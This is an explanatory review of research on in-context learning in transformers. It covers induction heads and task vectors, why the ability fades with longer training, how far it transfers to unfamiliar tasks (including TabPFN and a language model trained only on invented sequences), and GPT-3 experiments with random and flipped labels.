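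The heads involved attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would. But when Todd and colleagues tested them on other text with repeated tokens, not all behaved like induction heads. Copying tokens and representing a task therefore seem to be partly separate.

### Two mechanisms in one network

Gibson and colleagues found both kinds of mechanism in their two-layer transformer, one for counting and the other for identifying memorized chains. To locate them, they replaced the signal on each connection between parts of the network with its average, one connection at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed.

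The counting method uses a form of induction head. The second attention layer finds every earlier occurrence of the current item and averages the items that came next. If the current item is "A", and earlier "A"s were followed by "B" three times and "C" once, the method gives "B" a probability of about three quarters.

To identify a chain, the second layer instead attends to the whole sequence. It averages codes for all the neighboring pairs into one task vector. The network's final block then combines this vector with the current item to retrieve stored probabilities. When the researchers inserted the task vector from one chain's sequence while the network processed a sequence from another chain, the network made predictions for the first chain. The vector mainly encoded how likely each training chain was, not the frequencies of pairs in the sequence. This is close to the calculation that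 Xie and colleagues describe, and the task vector works much like a function vector.

A network that uses a task vector can still learn unfamiliar tasks. Gibson and colleagues built a smaller model that could form a task vector but not an induction head. It memorized its training chains when there were few of them, but learned to estimate the probabilities of new chains when there were very many and the vector had about 100 numbers, enough for every pair of the ten possible items. The same circuit can therefore support either retrieval or learning, depending on its capacity and the variety of its training tasks.

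### One procedure or several?

Some of these accounts are compatible because they describe different things. Bayesian inference specifies which predictions a network should make, gradient descent is one way to calculate predictions, and attention heads are parts of the network that can do the calculation. In Raventós's regression problem, for example, gradient descent with a suitable penalty on large coefficients can reach the same solution as ridge regression, the Bayes-optimal method, so a network could fit both descriptions.

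Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads could be a special case of gradient descent. If the dot product of two tokens is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they differ, the formula for one gradient step adds up the values attached to exact matches. In the regression example, the query (1, 0) matches only the first example, so the formula returns that example's value, 2. When inputs match only partly, the formula combines several values, which literal copying can't do.

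Other differences are real. Gradient descent and second-order methods compute an answer through different steps, so a network can't be following both in the same calculation. Retrieving a known task and estimating a new one from the examples can give the same answer on familiar tasks but not on unfamiliar ones. In large language models, experiments that remove or insert induction heads and function vectors provide direct evidence for them. The evidence for Bayesian inference is mixed and comes mostly from the models' behavior. Gradient descent has the least support in these models, because the detailed matches come from small networks trained on regression.

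The evidence favors several procedures over one general learning algorithm, and even the more general procedures have limits. An induction head can handle any tokens, but only if the answer follows an earlier match for the current token. The regression layer can handle new coefficients, but its step size is suited to inputs of the size used in training. Procedures can still share parts, and larger models may combine them in ways that small ones can't. Musat and colleagues show that simple actions, such as comparing two tokens or moving back one position, are enough to build circuits for many lookup tasks, including ones where the result of one lookup starts the next.

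A model's success after a few examples doesn't show whether it learned the task from them or recognized one it already knew. Testing it on tasks that could not have been in its training data is more informative, because recognition alone should fail there.

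## Why can in-context learning disappear with more training?

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, when transformers trained only on bursty sequences showed no sign of losing their ability to learn from context. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) extended the same training to up to 50 million steps. In-context accuracy peaked after step 500,000 and then declined, while in-weights accuracy slowly rose. Training loss fell throughout, so a developer monitoring only the loss would have missed the decline.

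Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning decline when some training sequences were not bursty, which made memorizing useful. But in the longer runs every sequence was bursty, so the model could always get the right label by matching and copying.

A network can still reduce its loss after it gets every answer right. Its loss is about 0.01 nats when it gives the correct label a probability of 99 percent, and about 0.001 nats at 99.9 percent. Attention always puts a little weight on the wrong positions, so a network that relies on matching may keep giving the wrong labels a little probability. Singh and colleagues suggest that stored labels reduce this remaining loss, though they did not test the idea directly.

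The decline appeared under a wide range of conditions:

| Change in training | Peak of in-context accuracy | Decline afterward |
|---|---|---|
| More character classes | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings per class (10 to 20) | Higher | Faster |
| Wider network | Higher | Slower |
| Deeper network | No consistent effect | About the same |
| Unequal class frequencies (Zipf exponent 1) | Much later | Slow |
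| Token embeddings from a language model instead of drawings | Lower and earlier | Sooner |

Only L2 regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, seemed to stop the decline. At moderate strengths, in-context accuracy held steady throughout training, but the networks learned little or nothing in their weights. Stronger penalties brought the decline back. The penalty helped when applied only to the layers that process each position separately, where earlier research locates much of a transformer's stored information, but not when applied only to the attention layers. This suggests that in-context learning fades because in-weights learning displaces it.

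### What takes its place

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a transformer with only two attention layers. Each sequence contained two labelled drawings and a query, and one of the drawings always showed the same character as the query.

Suppose one character has the label 24 throughout training and another has the label 25. The researchers swapped the two labels in the context and asked the network for the first character's label. Early in training the network answered 25, as the context indicated, but later it answered 24, the label it had learned in training.

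Ordinary memorizing doesn't explain this, because the network did little better than chance when the label 24 was missing from the context. When 24 was present next to an unrelated character, the network ranked it above the other label 98.7 percent of the time. It had learned which label belongs to which character well enough to pick the right one out of two, but not well enough to produce it without seeing it in the context. The researchers call this mixed strategy "context-constrained in-weights learning".

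Both strategies use the second layer to find the label that fits the query and copy it. They differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, the two layers form an induction circuit, in which each label's position also carries information about the drawing before it. For the mixed strategy, each label's position attends to itself. The researchers believe that position then carries a learned, typical image of the character that the label stood for in training.

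To check this, the researchers took networks from different points in training and replaced their second layer with the one from the end of training. Except early in training, this hardly changed the networks' behavior, even though they switched from one strategy to the other over that period. When the researchers instead kept the first layer from one point in training and took the rest of the network from later points, the network kept the strategy it had at the earlier point.

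The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the researchers assigned new labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when they gave it a fully trained second layer from an ordinary run. Because that layer had earlier served in-context learning, they repeated the test with layers from a network trained only on sequences that the mixed strategy could solve. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that training helped, but earlier and later ones did not. In-context learning therefore seems to emerge while the mixed strategy is only partly formed. Once the mixed strategy had fully formed, training on bursty sequences no longer produced in-context learning.

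A small mathematical model captures this combination of help and rivalry. Leaving out some detail, its loss is:

loss = (in-context error + μ) × mixed error + α × overlap

The two strategies share some parts, and each also has one part of its own. The overlap term penalizes having both strategies' own parts at once. If both errors start at 1, μ is 0.1 and the overlap is zero, the loss starts at 1.1. Perfecting in-context learning reduces it to 0.1, but perfecting the mixed strategy reduces it to zero. The mixed strategy's own part is larger and slower to learn, so in simulations in-context learning appears first and the mixed strategy later replaces it. If μ is zero, both strategies can reach the same loss, and in-context learning stays because it is learned faster.

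This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. The researchers replaced the matching drawing in the context with an exact copy of the query, which makes matching as reliable as possible. Each character still had 20 drawings, so memorizing was no easier. In-context learning then persisted in the small transformer, and it showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer network from the 2023 experiments. Bratulić and colleagues had already found that exact copies help in-context learning appear. Text is full of exact copies, so training on it may also help in-context learning persist.

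### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the same rise and fall without looking inside the network. They describe a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of two ideal predictors like those of Raventós and colleagues: a memorizing predictor, and a generalizing one that assumes the whole distribution from which the training tasks came. The weight on the memorizing predictor is:

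weight = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−η))

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The first term of η measures fit. N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. The second term measures complexity. K_M and K_G are the lengths of the shortest programs for the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The researchers estimated these lengths by compressing each predictor's code and data and measuring the file size. The memorizing predictor's program is usually longer because it has to include a list of tasks.

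Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network behaves like the generalizing predictor. As N grows, the memorizing predictor's better fit eventually outweighs its complexity. The same trade-off can explain why Gibson and colleagues' network switched from counting to memorizing, since memorized probabilities, once learned, predict the training chains better than counting does.

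The weights are equal when η is zero, which happens at:

N = (complexity term ÷ (γ × ΔL))^(1 ÷ (1−α))

If α were 0.5, the exponent would be 2, so doubling the complexity term would make the change take four times as long. Adding tasks also tends to bring the two predictors closer together. If ΔL halved at the same time, the change would take 16 times as long. As ΔL approaches zero, the time approaches infinity, so in practice in-context learning would never disappear.

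The researchers fitted only α, β and γ, using some of the training runs, and then used the formula to predict the transformers' outputs in other runs too. Averaged over many versions of each task, the formula explained 97 percent of the variance in regression, matched 92 percent of the classifications, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' predictions about urns. The fitted complexity penalty β was smaller for wider networks, which is consistent with the finding that they memorized more.

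This is an impressive fit for three parameters, but they must be refitted for each kind of task, so the formula can't predict when a new kind of network will change. The researchers also chose tasks on which two predictors account for nearly all of a transformer's behavior, and they tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. For the largest numbers of urns, the change came later than predicted.

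### How much data the change requires

In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) derive the timing from the data alone. Their training documents are random strings of words, each drawn from one of D topics. A topic is a list of probabilities for the K words in the vocabulary. This is Wurgaft and colleagues' urn problem with words in place of balls.

For a document on a new topic, the best prediction uses only the words so far:

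P(next word is a) = (earlier occurrences of a + 1) ÷ (words so far + K)

With a vocabulary of two words, this is Laplace's rule for coins. The specialized predictor instead stores all D topics and infers which one the document belongs to.

The simple rule becomes learnable after an amount of data that depends on the vocabulary and the length of the documents but not on the number of topics. Learning the topics themselves takes more than about D × K words, because a learner has to estimate nearly that many probabilities. Beyond that point, the extra loss of the best possible learner is approximately:

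extra loss = D × (K − 1) ÷ (2 × number of training words)

With 512 topics and 32 words, D × K is 16,384, or 128 documents of 128 words each. Ten times as much data would reduce the extra loss to about 0.05 nats. Doubling the number of topics doubles the data needed to specialize but leaves the first scale unchanged, so the simple rule prevails for longer.

Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on different amounts of data, and the results matched both scales without any fitted parameters. Loss on new topics fell at first, then rose steeply at around D × K words. They conclude that in-context learning must eventually disappear as the data grows, unless limits on the network's size, training or weights prevent this. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the number of training steps before the change grows faster than the number of tasks, whereas Cagnetta and Christensen found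 that the amount of data a well-tuned network needs grows in direct proportion to the number of tasks. These results need not conflict, because one is about training steps and the other is about data.

Cagnetta and Christensen also object to calling the later predictor "memorizing", because it stores topics rather than individual documents, and it predicts new documents on those topics better than the simple rule does. It also learns more efficiently on those topics, since the context it needs to recognize one grows only with the logarithm of D, while the simple rule needs on the order of K words to improve much on guessing. The network has become more efficient on familiar tasks and less efficient on unfamiliar ones, much like the learner that expected only 0.9 and 0.1 coins.

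Turnbull and Simon doubt that the change requires two competing circuits, and instead see the general solution as an early approximation to the memorizing one. They found that in-context learning also appeared and then faded in networks with fixed features, which cannot develop new circuits. Error on new regression tasks fell between about 100,000 and a million training samples and rose again after about 10 million. The effect therefore does not require competing circuits, though the exchanged layers are good evidence that circuits do compete in Singh and colleagues' transformer.

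### Does this happen in large language models?

All of these experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. Language models might still lose in-context learning, even though they rarely see the same text many times. Singh and colleagues' 12-layer networks almost never saw the same sequence twice either. The same pairings of characters with labels kept recurring, however, and a full run showed each of the 32,000 drawings roughly 450,000 times. The models described in *Pythia* (2023), for example, had 207 billion tokens of deduplicated text before any of it repeated, but facts and word meanings recur even in fresh text. In Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, too, new documents on old topics lead to specialization.

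Repeated text in the training data may separately harm in-context learning. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that repeating part of the training data damaged models' ability to copy from the context more than it damaged their general performance.

The variety of text is a better reason to expect in-context learning to last. Language contains an enormous number of rare words and topics, and in the experiments, both more classes and moderately unequal class frequencies delayed the decline. But ordinary text doesn't divide neatly into tasks, so we can't use the theory to predict when in-context learning would decline in a language model.

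Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found that real language models can lose the ability to infer an unfamiliar word's part of speech from context. They took sentences such as "The dog is happy" and replaced the noun and the adjective with random embeddings, which act as words the model has never seen. They then used a simple classifier to identify the noun from the model's internal state. In MultiBERTs, a family of models trained to fill in missing words, the classifier's accuracy rose early in the models' training and fell to chance by the end. The researchers saw a similar loss in Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the next token. For known words, the models' reliance on context declined more slowly.

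In-context learning probably disappears because trained embeddings come to differ from random ones, so the later layers can no longer handle an unfamiliar word. L2 regularization did not prevent this in small networks, but regularly resetting the embeddings did. Resetting them only during the first part of training let the networks keep the ability to learn in context and also memorize common words. The effect is narrow because most new words in a prompt consist of familiar tokens.

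Other evidence is mixed. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) found eight tasks on which Pythia 12B got worse during training while its general performance stayed high. One was Memo Trap, which asks a model to end a well-known phrase in an unusual way, so a decline suggests that memorized text increasingly overrides the prompt. Another was Pattern Match Suppression, which asks a model to break a pattern in the prompt, so a decline suggests that the model follows its context too closely.

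The clearest evidence against a general decline comes from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*. Their prompts define endings for invented words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The model sees one big object labelled "wug-or-um" and has to give the word for many big ones. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

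In OLMo-2-7B, a language model with public versions from throughout its training, the closest example influenced the answer most at first, but the requested meaning became more influential between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions passed chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the correct word unaided at about 3.6 trillion. This form of in-context learning was still improving very late in training. Yang and colleagues followed sixteen series of models, of which four clearly learned the task and eleven did not. A few had temporary reversals, but none of the successful ones ended back at chance.

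However, the endings changed with every prompt, so no memorized answer could replace the definitions. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning faded when the model could also reach the same answer using information stored in its weights. A language model could therefore keep getting better at applying new rules while relying less on its context for questions it can already answer from memory.

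## Does a learned learner work on tasks unlike those that produced it?

In most of the experiments so far, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues, for example, drew their training and test coefficients from one normal distribution. A harder test uses tasks that the training distribution could not have produced. The ideal learner for 0.9 and 0.1 coins fails this test, because no amount of data leads it to the right answer about a 0.6 coin. Trained networks only approximate ideal learners, so they might do better or worse.

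### Familiar functions and their combinations

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers to predict a function's values from examples. They used four classes of function:

- dense linear functions, which are weighted sums of 20 inputs
- sparse linear functions, in which only 2 of the 20 inputs count
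- small neural networks with random weights
- cosine waves of a single input, with random heights and frequencies

Some transformers were trained on one class of linear functions and others on a mixture of two. Functions in both classes have 20 inputs, but in one class all the inputs affect the output, and in the other only two do. Sixteen examples can't determine 20 coefficients but are usually enough to find two, so a good prediction from 16 examples depends on recognizing the class. Transformers trained on both classes did almost as well on each as transformers trained on that class alone, so they needed almost no extra examples to choose between the classes. Transformers trained on only one class did badly on the other, although both are linear.

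Yadlowsky and colleagues then tested functions that belonged to neither training class. A transformer trained on straight lines and cosine waves could continue either one, but its predictions for a sum of the two were reasonable only when one part dominated, and erratic when both contributed substantially. The researchers also tested unusual frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of a billion training functions had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. The transformers coped with fairly rare frequencies but failed at the extremes. The researchers suggest that in-context learning may depend more on how well the training data covers the possible functions than on a general ability to go beyond that data.

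### Leaving out part of the range

Goddard, Smith and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* by leaving part of a single class of tasks out of training. The tasks were linear functions of ten inputs, with coefficients scaled so that each task was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Nearby points are similar tasks, and opposite points have the same coefficients with the signs reversed. Each transformer trained only on tasks within a certain angle of one point, an area called a cap, which covers the whole sphere when the angle is 180°.

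With caps smaller than about 120°, the transformers learned new tasks inside the cap but did worse outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the cap's center. Adding noise to the targets raised the threshold to about 135°.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94 percent of the sphere's surface and a 135° cap covers more than 99 percent, so these caps leave out only a small share of tasks. In three dimensions, a 120° cap covers only 75 percent, but the threshold was still about 120°. The threshold therefore seems to depend more on the angle than on the share of tasks left out.

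A Bayes-optimal predictor could not succeed outside the cap, because its prior there is zero. Suppose the cap extends 120° from its center and the true task is at 150°. As examples accumulate, the predictor settles on the edge of the cap, 30° from the true task. The transformers succeeded because they had not fully learned the Bayes-optimal solution, as in Raventós's experiment.

Training on a narrow range of tasks also had a benefit. With only a few examples, transformers trained on caps of up to about 90° did better on tasks inside those caps than ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about the coefficients. But transformers trained on too few tasks spread over a wide cap did badly even on new tasks inside it.

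### When is a new task a mixture of old ones?

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of such results in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. Suppose each task is to learn a function of three inputs. In half of the training tasks the function depends only on the first input, and in the other half only on the second. They prove that a simplified attention layer trained this way can also learn functions that depend on both of these inputs, although none of the training tasks did, but it can't learn one that depends on the third.

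The layer multiplies each example's input by its target, adds up the results, and passes the total through a learned filter. Training sets the filter to keep the directions that training tasks used and to remove the rest. Mixtures of the first two inputs pass through, but the filter removes anything about the third, so more examples of it don't help. If the test tasks lie at an angle θ to everything the training tasks covered, the share of the signal that the layer loses is:

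lost share = sin²θ

It loses a quarter of the signal at 30° and all of it at 90°. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a small GPT-2-style transformer. They also trained transformers on multiples of three fixed curves, one curve at a time, and the transformers could then learn weighted sums of the curves.

This seems to contradict the failure with lines and waves. A likely reason is that the three curves never changed shape, so a transformer only had to estimate how much of each was present. Yadlowsky's waves varied in frequency, so a transformer had to estimate the frequency while separating the wave from the line.

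The theory doesn't fully explain the 120° threshold either. Even a narrow cap contains tasks pointing in ten independent directions, and every possible task is a combination of these. The simplified layer should therefore succeed on all tasks, given long enough contexts, but the transformers trained on narrow caps did not. An ordinary transformer can apparently learn a more specialized solution than the layer can represent.

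All the tasks in the theory are linear, even the sums of curves, because the only unknowns are the weights in a sum. Goddard and colleagues also found similar thresholds in a classification problem and in predicting the output of a tiny nonlinear network with 12 adjustable numbers. In those experiments too, only the numbers in the problem changed, not its form.

Changing the inputs can hurt a learned learner as much as changing the task. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an attention layer that learns to find the example whose input matches the query and copy its target. This procedure would work for any inputs, but the layer learns to recognize matches only among the inputs used in training. If the new inputs are at right angles to all the training inputs, the layer can't tell a match from a mismatch and does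 no better than random guessing.

Richer tasks, such as writing programs, are harder still. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested models that write programs, using test programs at a known distance from the training data. It reports that more diverse training raised the first-attempt success rate on unfamiliar programs from about 10 percent to about 19 percent.

### Practicing on invented tables

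In all these experiments, the researchers chose both the training tasks and the test tasks. Prior-fitted networks provide a more practical test because they train on invented data and then work on real data. The best known is TabPFN, which predicts missing values in one column of a table. A hospital's table might have a row for each patient, columns for age and test results, and a last column showing who recovered. TabPFN reads the complete rows as context and predicts the last column for new patients without changing its weights.

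To train TabPFN, a program repeatedly creates a set of variables that influence one another through random formulas, generates a table from them, and withholds some entries for the network to predict. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this program defines the network's prior. TabPFN's first version handled tables of up to 1,000 rows. The second, which Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, handled 10,000 rows and 500 columns, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026).

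*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, describes a later version that takes up to a million rows. The company reports that this family of models ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard set of 51 real tables. It also reports that the models beat the best conventional method, a neural network trained separately on each table, in 96 percent of comparisons. Practice on invented tables can therefore produce a learner that does better on real data from many fields than methods designed by people.

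On a more varied benchmark, carefully tuned conventional networks still outperformed it on very large tables and on tables where the new rows differed systematically from the old ones, for example because they came from another hospital or a later year. On tables with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional methods even when the new rows differed in this way. Prior Labs had adjusted the program that generates its training tables so that more of them had grouped rows, many columns, or columns with many categories. The developers thus improved transfer partly by making the training tables more like real ones.

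Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that further training on real tables also helped an earlier version, so the invented tables had not captured everything real ones have in common. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns more generally that what a network learns from invented tasks may not transfer if those tasks poorly reflect how real data arises.

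### A language model that never trained on language

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, applied the same method to sequences. Their Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM) is a transformer with 300 million parameters that trained on 150 billion bytes of invented data and no human language. A program generated each training sequence as follows:

1. It created between 8 and 32 nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1, and chose at random which nodes influence which.
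2. It gave each node a random formula for calculating its next value from the nodes that influence it. The formula could be a weighted sum, a polynomial or a small decision tree, among other types.
3. It ran the system step by step, usually with a little random noise. Most nodes changed at every step, but a few changed only every second, fourth or up to every 64th step.
4. At each step, it turned the first eight nodes into eight bits, according to whether each value was above or below zero. The eight bits made one byte.

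The other nodes stayed hidden, so the network had to infer their state from the bytes. The slow nodes linked bytes that were far apart. Every sequence came from a new system, so memorizing was useless. Computers also store text as bytes, so the trained network could process Wikipedia text without being modified.

Guessing evenly among all 256 possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. On Wikipedia in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, PFLM's loss fell steadily as it processed more text, reaching between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte after a million bytes. Its weights did not change, so all this improvement was in-context learning.

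Part of the fall from 8 bits comes from learning how computers store each script, so the fall is less dramatic than it looks. Hindi letters, for example, come from a block of 128 characters that take three bytes each. Ignoring spaces and punctuation, a predictor that used only this fact and treated all 128 characters as equally likely would need 7 bits for every three bytes, or about 2.3 bits per byte. Scores are also hard to compare across languages, because 0.9 bits per byte is 2.7 bits per character in a script with three bytes per character, but only about 0.9 bits per character in English.

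File compressors are a better comparison. Better predictions allow a file to be compressed into fewer bits, so predictors and compressors can both be measured in bits per byte of the original file. The program gzip replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies. PPMd predicts each byte from what followed the same few bytes earlier in the file. A bigram model uses only the previous byte. Like PFLM, all three start a file with no information about its subject. The table shows bits per byte, where lower is better, on samples of about half a million bytes.

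| Data | PFLM | PPMd | gzip | Bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 2.36 |
| Source code | 1.54 | 1.82 | 2.40 | 3.76 |
| DNA | 1.94 | 2.09 | 2.25 | 1.99 |
| Piano music | 2.63 | 2.99 | 3.93 | 3.59 |
| Proteins | 3.89 | 4.13 | 4.44 | 4.21 |
| Speech | 4.18 | 4.90 | 6.35 | 5.32 |

PFLM did best on all six. It needed about 15 percent fewer bits than PPMd on source code and speech. On DNA the gain over the bigram model was under 3 percent, and storing each of the four letters in two bits would come close to PFLM's score. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich report no compressor scores for Wikipedia, so we don't know how large the advantage is on ordinary text. The scores in the table also exclude the size of the predictor, and PFLM's weights would fill hundreds of megabytes, far more than gzip or PPMd.

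Ordinary language models still predict Wikipedia better than PFLM, as the researchers acknowledge. These models have already been trained on a vast amount of English text before they read the first sentence. PFLM learns from a much smaller sample of English, and needs about 200,000 words to reach its best score.

### How much of this is transfer?

PFLM's designers set the ranges for its random systems according to how well the trained network predicted natural language, so real text influenced which invented sequences the network trained on. The network still had to learn each language from its context, because a few dozen settings can't contain a vocabulary or a grammar. The results on DNA, music and speech are clearer evidence of transfer, because the designers did not choose the settings for those.

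A predictor can also do well without understanding what it reads. It can save many bits by learning spelling, common phrases and the standard layout of articles, and nothing in PFLM's training connects words to the things they describe. After reading 8,192 examples of which of two three-digit numbers is larger, PFLM was right 97 percent of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68 percent when they differed by about a fifteenth. It had learned something about size, but not the exact rule of comparing digits from left to right. When counting upward, it took longer to learn steps in which a digit carries over, such as 1,999 to 2,000.

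PFLM did better on some sequences that follow a fixed rule. The Rudin–Shapiro sequence passes simple statistical tests for randomness, but each term depends on the binary digits of its position. PFLM's prediction loss on it fell from 1 bit per symbol to 0.04 after a million symbols. On the binary digits of π, its loss stayed at 1 bit per symbol, no better than guessing.

PFLM scored well at predicting which whole numbers are prime, but its score requires little more than noticing that every second number is never prime. Near one million, a predictor that knows only how common primes are would have an average loss of 0.37 bits per number, and PFLM's loss was 0.28. A predictor that also knew that large even numbers are never prime would have a loss of about 0.30, and ruling out multiples of three as well would reduce it to about 0.25.

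### Training on every possible program

Instead of designing a prior for one kind of data, researchers could try to include every pattern that a computer can generate. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method from the 1960s, does this by considering all possible programs and giving shorter ones more weight:

prior weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. If some program generates the data, the method's total prediction error stays below a limit that depends on the length of the shortest such program. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop.

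Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained the networks to predict the output. They then tested the networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. Transformers transferred best to these tasks, but the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs transferred best to a family of random sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. In separate experiments, transformers trained directly on the test families did poorly on sequences four times as long as those in training.

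PFLM's transfer looks much stronger, but the two studies differ in network size, training and context length, so this doesn't prove that its narrower prior caused the difference. Grau-Moya and colleagues do point out a problem with the broader prior, since random programs rarely resemble the tasks people care about. A random program could in principle play chess, but a generator would almost never produce one that does.

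A network can look nearly perfect on average and still do very badly on a rare task. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a task has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. The ideal Bayesian predictor's total squared error on it is at most about 7, however long the sequence. If a network's average loss is just 0.1 bits per sequence above the ideal, the bound on its error for the same task rises to about 120, and the paper proves that extra error of this order can occur. Yet averaged over all tasks in proportion to their frequency, the network's extra error is at most 0.07.

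### What transfer seems to require

How different two subjects look is a poor guide to whether learning will transfer between them. Learning transferred from random networks of nodes to Wikipedia but not from lines and waves to a line plus a wave, although the first pair seems much less alike. This may be because a procedure suited to the random systems is also useful for text. In both, patterns recur, and hidden circumstances, some of which change slowly, affect what comes next. Similarly, Kirsch's transformer could apply a method learned on handwritten digits to pictures of clothing because similar images tended to share a label in both. By contrast, a transformer that chooses between fitting a line and fitting a wave has no procedure for fitting both at once.

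It also helps if the training distribution gives the new task some probability. The noise in PFLM's generator gives every possible sequence of bytes at least a tiny probability, so Wikipedia is not strictly out-of-distribution for PFLM, and an ideal predictor could learn from it. The tasks outside Goddard's cap had zero probability, so transformers could solve them only by departing from what an ideal predictor would do.

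If a type of task is possible but rare in training, developers can make it more common. Li and Teng calculate that if a fraction λ of the training data comes from one family of tasks, the guarantee for that family depends on λ, no matter how rare the family was before. With λ at 10 percent and the same gap of 0.1 bits, the network's extra error is at most about 6. This gives a mathematical justification for Prior Labs' use of invented tables. But developers can do this only for kinds of task they think of before training.

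## Do large language models learn new things from context or recall what they know?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers generated the training tasks themselves, so they knew which test tasks were new. This is harder to know for a large language model, because its training text covers so much of what people write about. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, could not tell whether the model learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognized tasks from its training. They expected the answer to vary by task. They thought the ability to translate must come largely from training, for example, but a model might learn an odd way of scrambling words from the prompt.

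### What GPT-3 gained from examples

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained seven smaller versions for comparison. In few-shot prompting, the researchers typically put 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, followed by a new question, and the model continued the text. They also tried prompts with one example, and prompts with an instruction but no examples.

Average scores across 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose faster when the prompt included examples. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models were better meta-learners. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest model.

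| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restore a word whose letters have rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restore a word spelled backward | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Add two four-digit numbers | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

Examples helped GPT-3 least on trivia, leaving aside the task of restoring reversed words, which no version of the model could do. One trivia question rarely reveals the answer to another, so the examples could do little more than show what kind of answer to give. They helped much more when the model had to remove inserted symbols, for example to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". But more than half of that gain came from the first example, which may have taught the model a new skill or only shown it which existing skill to use.

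Later models far exceed these scores. To find out where such abilities come from, researchers began to tamper with the examples.

### Random labels

Suppose a prompt contains 16 film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative". In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in such prompts with random ones. A system that relied on the examples to learn which reviews are positive would then have to guess. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points.

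Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the texts with random sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels in the ordinary way. Examples without labels or without texts helped little or not at all. The models apparently used the examples to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. They already connected praise with the word "positive".

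Min and colleagues conclude that these models did not learn new tasks from their prompts, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the examples. They add that a broader definition of learning would include adapting to the format and the possible answers.

One of the six models, MetaICL, was a version of GPT-2 with further training on many tasks, each with examples in the input. Random labels lowered its performance by less than one point, although one might expect this explicit meta-learning to make it rely more on the labels. Min and colleagues suggest that such training encourages a model to use the simplest features of the examples and ignore the rest. The training tasks had meaningful labels, so recognizing the task was often enough, a shortcut that Santoro's reshuffled labels prevent.

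There are exceptions to these averages. For example, random labels lowered the score of one model, GPT-J, by nearly 14 points on judging the tone of financial news. More importantly, a model that can do a task without correct labels might still be able to use them.

### Flipped labels and meaningless ones

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models examples that contradicted what they already knew. In the examples, they labelled every positive review "negative" and vice versa, but they scored the models' answers by the original labels. A model that ignored the examples would keep a high score, and one that followed them would fall below 50 percent.

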